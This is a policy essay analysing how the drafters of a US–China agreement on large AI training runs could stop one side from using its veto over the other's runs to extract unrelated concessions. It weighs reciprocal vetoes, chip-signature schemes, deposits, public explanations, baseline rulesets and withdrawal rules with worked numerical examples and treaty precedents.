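Even if the United States and China insist on keeping a veto over the largest training runs, an agreement's drafters can change how much each side loses from a refusal. In the base case, A loses 10 a month by waiting and B loses 2 by refusing. An agreement can narrow that gap by increasing B's loss from refusing or reducing A's loss from waiting.

### Letting A refuse in return

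Reciprocal vetoes let A block B's runs whenever B blocks one of A's. In the worked example, this raises B's monthly loss from 2 to 8 and cuts the concession from 24 to 6. Reciprocal vetoes do much less against a state that trains little. If A's counter-refusal added only 2 to B's monthly loss, for a total of 4, B could still expect a concession of 18.

B can also choose when to refuse. Suppose B trains one frontier model a year and refuses A's run just after finishing its own. If B's next run is five months away, A's counter-refusal hurts B only in the sixth month. B then loses 18 in total while A loses 60, so the concession is (60 − 18) / 2 = 21.

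The same problem arises in trade law. When a government ignores a WTO ruling, the winning side may raise tariffs against it, but a small importer can't do much harm that way. In 2000 WTO arbitrators allowed Ecuador, which had won a dispute with the European Union over bananas, to suspend some of its protection of European intellectual property instead. Ecuador never did so, and the two sides settled the following year. An AI agreement could similarly let A withhold something else that B gets through the agreement, such as chips or chip-making machines. If A responded with tariffs, the two governments would again be trading AI approvals for concessions in other disputes.

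If the agreement has a closed list of grounds for refusal, A can't lawfully refuse a flawless run by B just because B refused one of A's. A separate clause would have to let A withhold its signatures until B signs, and specify when that right begins. If it begins at once, B loses 8 a month even when it sincerely fears A's model, and may sign for a run it should have stopped. If it begins only after a technical panel has rejected B's objection, B loses nothing extra by refusing honestly, but it can also make a linked demand at little loss while the panel deliberates.

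Reciprocal vetoes could also make both sides too agreeable, since two governments that each want to train a risky model could approve each other's requests and put everyone else at risk. Outsiders would have some protection if a technical body tested the models and could publish what it found. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, that body may share detailed information with the public if its director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

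### One signature for every chip

B has more to lose if its refusal also stops its own chips. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a veto of this kind in *d/acc* (2025). He wanted the world to be able to cut available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, to buy time to prepare for superintelligent AI. Every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

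The three bodies would in effect sign a statement that AI chips may run this week. The statement would not name a device, so anyone who obtained it for one data centre could use it in all the others. Buterin adds that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record kept by many computers, so that a signatory could not pass them privately to its friends. He thinks this would make it much harder to exempt particular users, such as armed forces. He also prefers the scheme to export controls, which he thinks rely on trusting only one side.

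Buterin had international bodies in mind, but the design also matters for a veto between rivals. If B controlled one of the three signatures, it could stop A's chips only by also stopping its own. How much this protects A depends on what the signature covers, as the table shows for a six-month refusal.

| B's monthly loss | Concession if the signature covers only frontier training (A loses 10) | Concession if it covers every industrial AI chip (A loses 15) |
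|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 39 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 7 | 9 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 15 |

In the middle column, B has no leverage once its own loss reaches 10. In the right-hand column, which is closer to Buterin's proposal, A also loses the use of its existing models. B would then have to lose more than 7 a month before its leverage fell below what an ordinary veto over one run gives it. A state with few AI chips would therefore gain leverage from the single signature. It could gain more by stockpiling chips that lack the component, so inspectors would have to find those chips.

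The design also makes the veto less precise. To stop one of A's models, B would have to halt industrial AI everywhere, so it would probably hesitate unless the danger was extreme. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap because he thinks whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### Deposits that B could lose

Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) studied firms that back a promise with a "hostage", something valuable that they lose if they break the promise. B could likewise leave a deposit that it forfeits if a panel finds that its refusal was linked to another dispute. American federal courts similarly require anyone seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an opponent from acting until the trial, to put up money, in most cases, to cover the opponent's losses if the order proves wrong. The rule exempts the federal government, so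 Washington may not welcome a deposit requirement in a treaty.

Suppose the panel catches half of B's linked refusals. B then expects to lose 12 plus half of the deposit if it carries out a six-month refusal. If the forfeited money goes to a third party, a deposit of 96 removes B's leverage, because B expects to lose 12 + 48 = 60, the same as A. If the money goes to A, a deposit of 48 is enough, because A's expected loss falls to 60 − 24 = 36 and B's rises to 12 + 24 = 36.

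The deposit can be smaller if A receives it when it is forfeited, but A would then profit whenever the panel condemned a refusal and might try to provoke one. Williamson illustrated this danger with a king who loves his two daughters equally. The king should offer the ugly one as a hostage, he remarked, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. A good deposit is therefore worth a lot to the state that gives it and very little to whoever holds it.

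The deposit also makes honest refusals more expensive. If the panel wrongly rules against one honest refusal in ten, a deposit of 96 adds an expected 9.6 to the cost of each, and B might let a mildly worrying run go ahead. Limiting refusals to two months reduces this problem. A then loses only 20 by waiting and B loses 4, so a deposit of 32 is enough if the money goes to a third party, and it adds an expected 3.2 to the cost of an honest refusal.

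Someone has to hold the deposit where neither side can seize it. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022, so Beijing is unlikely to leave a large deposit within their reach. The agreement could take away rights instead. For example, a state caught making a linked refusal might lose for a year the right to refuse on general security grounds, although its rival's training runs would then get less scrutiny.

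### Making B explain itself

Publicity is a penalty that is easier to impose, and the UN has tried it. Just Security's *The U.N. General Assembly’s Veto Initiative Turns One* (2023) traces the initiative to years of frustration with vetoes that blocked action against atrocities, a frustration that Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought to a head. On 26 April 2022 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein had championed. No state asked for a vote on it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution*.

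The UN General Assembly's resolution *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of a veto to debate the situation, unless it is already holding an emergency session on it. The state that cast the veto may speak first, and the Assembly invites the Security Council to send a report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate. The resolution does not require the vetoing state to give its real reasons. Even so, *In Hindsight* (2026), from the independent organisation Security Council Report, calls it the first action by a UN body to modify how states use the veto.

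Vetoes became more frequent after the resolution. In the UN General Assembly's 2024 debate, Italy's delegate counted nine in the period under review, three times as many as a year earlier. Security Council Report (2026) found that permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, and cast four vetoes in 2025. United Nations University counted 20 vetoes under the new procedure by the end of the Assembly's session in September 2026. The Assembly held the new debate on 14 of them and took up the other six in emergency sessions, but permanent members did not visibly hold back. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza gave them more to veto, and nobody can say how many vetoes they would have cast without the resolution.

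Supporters also value the procedure because it involves all the UN's members, which is why one speaker quoted in UN News' *General Assembly debates Security Council's rising veto use* (2024) called it a breakthrough.

A public hearing would probably do even less about linked refusals, because a state can still hide its real reasons. China explained its Macedonian veto at length in 1999 without mentioning Taiwan. A would mainly gain a record of B's explanation, which an arbitrator could compare with what B says about the next run.

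The draft by Scher and colleagues contains a better model, written for a different purpose. The draft allows a state to sabotage or even bomb facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligent AI, but the state must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and commit to stop once those conditions are met. The draft requires nothing like this from an inspector who refuses to sign. If B had to publish its conditions for signing and commit to sign once A met them, it could not add a demand later without openly breaking its word. B could put technical details in a confidential annex to avoid revealing A's methods.

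### Giving A useful work while it waits

In the worked example, A's chips were worth 15 a month in the blocked run and 5 in their next-best use. If the agreement permitted enough other work to raise the second figure to 11, A would lose only 4 a month, and the concession would be (4 − 2) × 6 / 2 = 6. The concession is the same with reciprocal vetoes, but here it would not depend on how much B trains.

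If the veto is built into A's chips, the permitted work depends on the baseline ruleset, the computations a chip always allows. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights and suggest it might protect two kinds of computation. One is anything run on a small group of chips with slow outside connections, at roughly the scale a malicious actor could reach anyway with consumer hardware. The other is any workload that certain authorities have ever approved, such as running a model they have confirmed to be safe. That approval would be irrevocable, so A's hospitals and firms could keep using the model whatever B refused later.

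Early versions of the hardware may have to omit a baseline, though Aarne and Petrie think designers could perhaps add one later. Any size limit in the baseline would become too high as training methods improved.

Owners could also split up a large system. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, a model made of several neural networks that each handle a particular kind of input. The networks exchange little information during training, so a chip can't easily detect whether it is training a whole model or one part of a larger one. A could train each part on a separate group of permitted chips. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller parts to perform worse, so a size limit would still have some effect if drafters set it cautiously. They also suggest that regulators could ask developers for basic facts about their runs and look for many similar runs happening at once.

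Irrevocable approvals are also risky because someone may discover a dangerous use for a model after it is approved. Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting an old model could make it perform much better on a critical test. They think it is much harder to check that nobody is using an existing model for dangerous work than to check that nobody is training a new one. A drafter could let an independent panel withdraw approval on new evidence without giving B that power.

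An agreement that relies on inspectors can protect existing models without special chips. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so Scher and colleagues suggest that chips joined by slow cables would effectively be unable to train. A could wire part of its data centres this way, and B's inspectors would have no reason to interfere with those chips during a dispute.

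Protecting existing models still leaves A losing 10 a month. To reduce that to 4, A would also need training work that requires no new signature. It could build up a reserve of runs that B has already approved and start one of those when B blocks the run A wanted.

This helps most during short refusals, because a great power would probably not accept being kept out of frontier research for long. Suppose A loses 4 in the first month, and its monthly loss grows by 1 each month as its rivals' models improve. Over a six-month refusal, A would lose 39 instead of 24, and the concession would rise from 6 to 13.5.

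### Suspending the agreement in return

A could also stop keeping its side of the agreement. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other may suspend or end the treaty, wholly or in part. If the treaty has many parties, a state that the breach specially affects may suspend it only between itself and the offender. An exception applies when one state's breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually illustrate this exception with disarmament, but a single refused signature would hardly qualify.

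A cannot use this remedy unless B has broken a rule, and a linked refusal would probably break none under Scher and colleagues' draft. A drafter who wants A to be able to respond should prohibit linked refusals and state that the prohibition is essential to the agreement. Someone other than B must also decide whether B violated the prohibition. The draft sets short deadlines, giving a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. But the Executive Council decides whether there was a violation, and B can veto the finding.

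Customary international law also allows countermeasures, in which an injured state suspends some of its duties towards the offender until the offender complies. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Withholding A's signature from B's runs would fit these conditions well, but starting the blocked run would not, because A owes its duty not to train without approval to every member of the agreement, including states such as Japan or Brazil that had done nothing wrong.

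Suspending a treaty can itself be a form of linkage. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, its last remaining nuclear arms treaty with the United States, citing American support for Ukraine.

### The threat to leave

Suppose B can refuse for 12 months. A would lose 120 by waiting and B would lose 24, so the formula gives a concession of 48. Now suppose A could instead leave the agreement. A would lose 60, mostly from sanctions and a renewed race, and B would lose 50. A would rather leave than wait, and B knows this, so these are the losses if the talks fail. An equal split then gives B a concession of (60 − 50) / 2 = 5.

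The threat is weaker against shorter refusals. A would lose 60 whether it waited out a six-month refusal or left, so B would have no reason to believe that A would leave.

A remains bound until its notice period ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. With that notice, A would lose 30 during the three months and 60 by leaving, a total of 90, which is still less than 120. B would lose 6 and then 50, and the concession would be (90 − 56) / 2 = 17. With 12 months' notice, A would lose 120 before it could leave, so its threat to leave would not be credible.

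Scher and colleagues chose a 12-month notice period for withdrawal, as in the Outer Space Treaty, and added conditions that they do not readily find in earlier treaties. A state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests. During the notice period it must hand over its large AI chip clusters and its advanced chip-making machines, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it still faces sabotage or attack if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligent AI. They fear that if one country left to race ahead on AI, others would follow. They also note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

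The paper mentions stronger measures that its draft agreement does not adopt. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's large data centres. All new chips could require continuing approval from several states. Or members could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

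All of these would deter a state from leaving to build something dangerous, but they would also trap a state that wanted to escape a rival's demands. A could hardly threaten to leave over a refused training run if leaving meant losing its chips. The permanent switch is especially dangerous because B could make demands without waiting for a request from A. If both countries had one, each might be afraid to use it, but a country with fewer data centres would have less to fear.

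Making it easy to leave is risky too. If A could withdraw on 90 days' notice for any reason, it could do so when its laboratories found a method that promised a decisive lead, and everyone else would have three months to respond. A drafter could keep the long notice period and shorten it only for a state that a panel has found to be the victim of, say, two linked refusals in a year. B could then avoid triggering the shorter period by not making linked refusals. But if A already wanted to leave, it would have some incentive to provoke them.

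A smaller remedy is to suspend only B's veto. If a panel found that B had made a linked refusal, A could train without B's signature for a year, while inspections, reporting and any ban on the very largest runs stayed in force. This would relieve A without giving it a reason to abandon the agreement, though only the panel could then stop A from starting a dangerous run too small for the ban to cover.

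### The Taiwan case under a combined draft

Suppose an agreement combines a two-month limit on refusals with reciprocal vetoes. A has its chips ready and applies on 1 March. B tells A privately that it will sign once A cancels the arms sale to Taiwan, but publicly gives a technical objection. A responds by refusing to sign off on B's runs.

If neither side gives way, A's run starts on 1 May. By then A has lost 20 and B has lost 16, so the formula gives a concession of (10 − 8) × 2 / 2 = 2, about what A loses in six days of delay. A would lose 40 by cancelling the sale, which is less than it would lose by waiting out a six-month refusal but twice what it loses by waiting two months, so the time limit alone is enough to save the sale. Reciprocal vetoes matter for smaller demands, such as postponing an announcement, because without them B could expect a concession of 8.

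These results depend on assumptions that could fail:

| What happens | A's monthly loss | B's monthly loss | Length in months | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement works as planned | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B has no run for A to block | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| B gains 4 a month from A's delay | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A panel wrongly extends the refusal to six months | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| All three | 10 | −2 | 6 | 36 |

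The last row is worse than the base case, and a state that is behind in AI could easily be in that position. It would then have a strong reason to press the panel for an extension.

B could also refuse repeatedly. If A plans three frontier runs a year and B blocks each for two months, A could lose half the year. An annual limit on the total days B can block runs without the panel's support would prevent this, but B would then save its days for the run that mattered most to A.

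B could still apply pressure in other ways outside the agreement. Carnegie found that coercion moves elsewhere when institutions block one route, so B might restrict rare-earth exports on 2 May. If so, the agreement would have protected the training run but not the arms sale.

If B really had found a danger in A's model and the panel did not understand it in time, the run would still start on 1 May. And if the dispute over Taiwan turned into fighting, neither government would be likely to wait for the other's signature.
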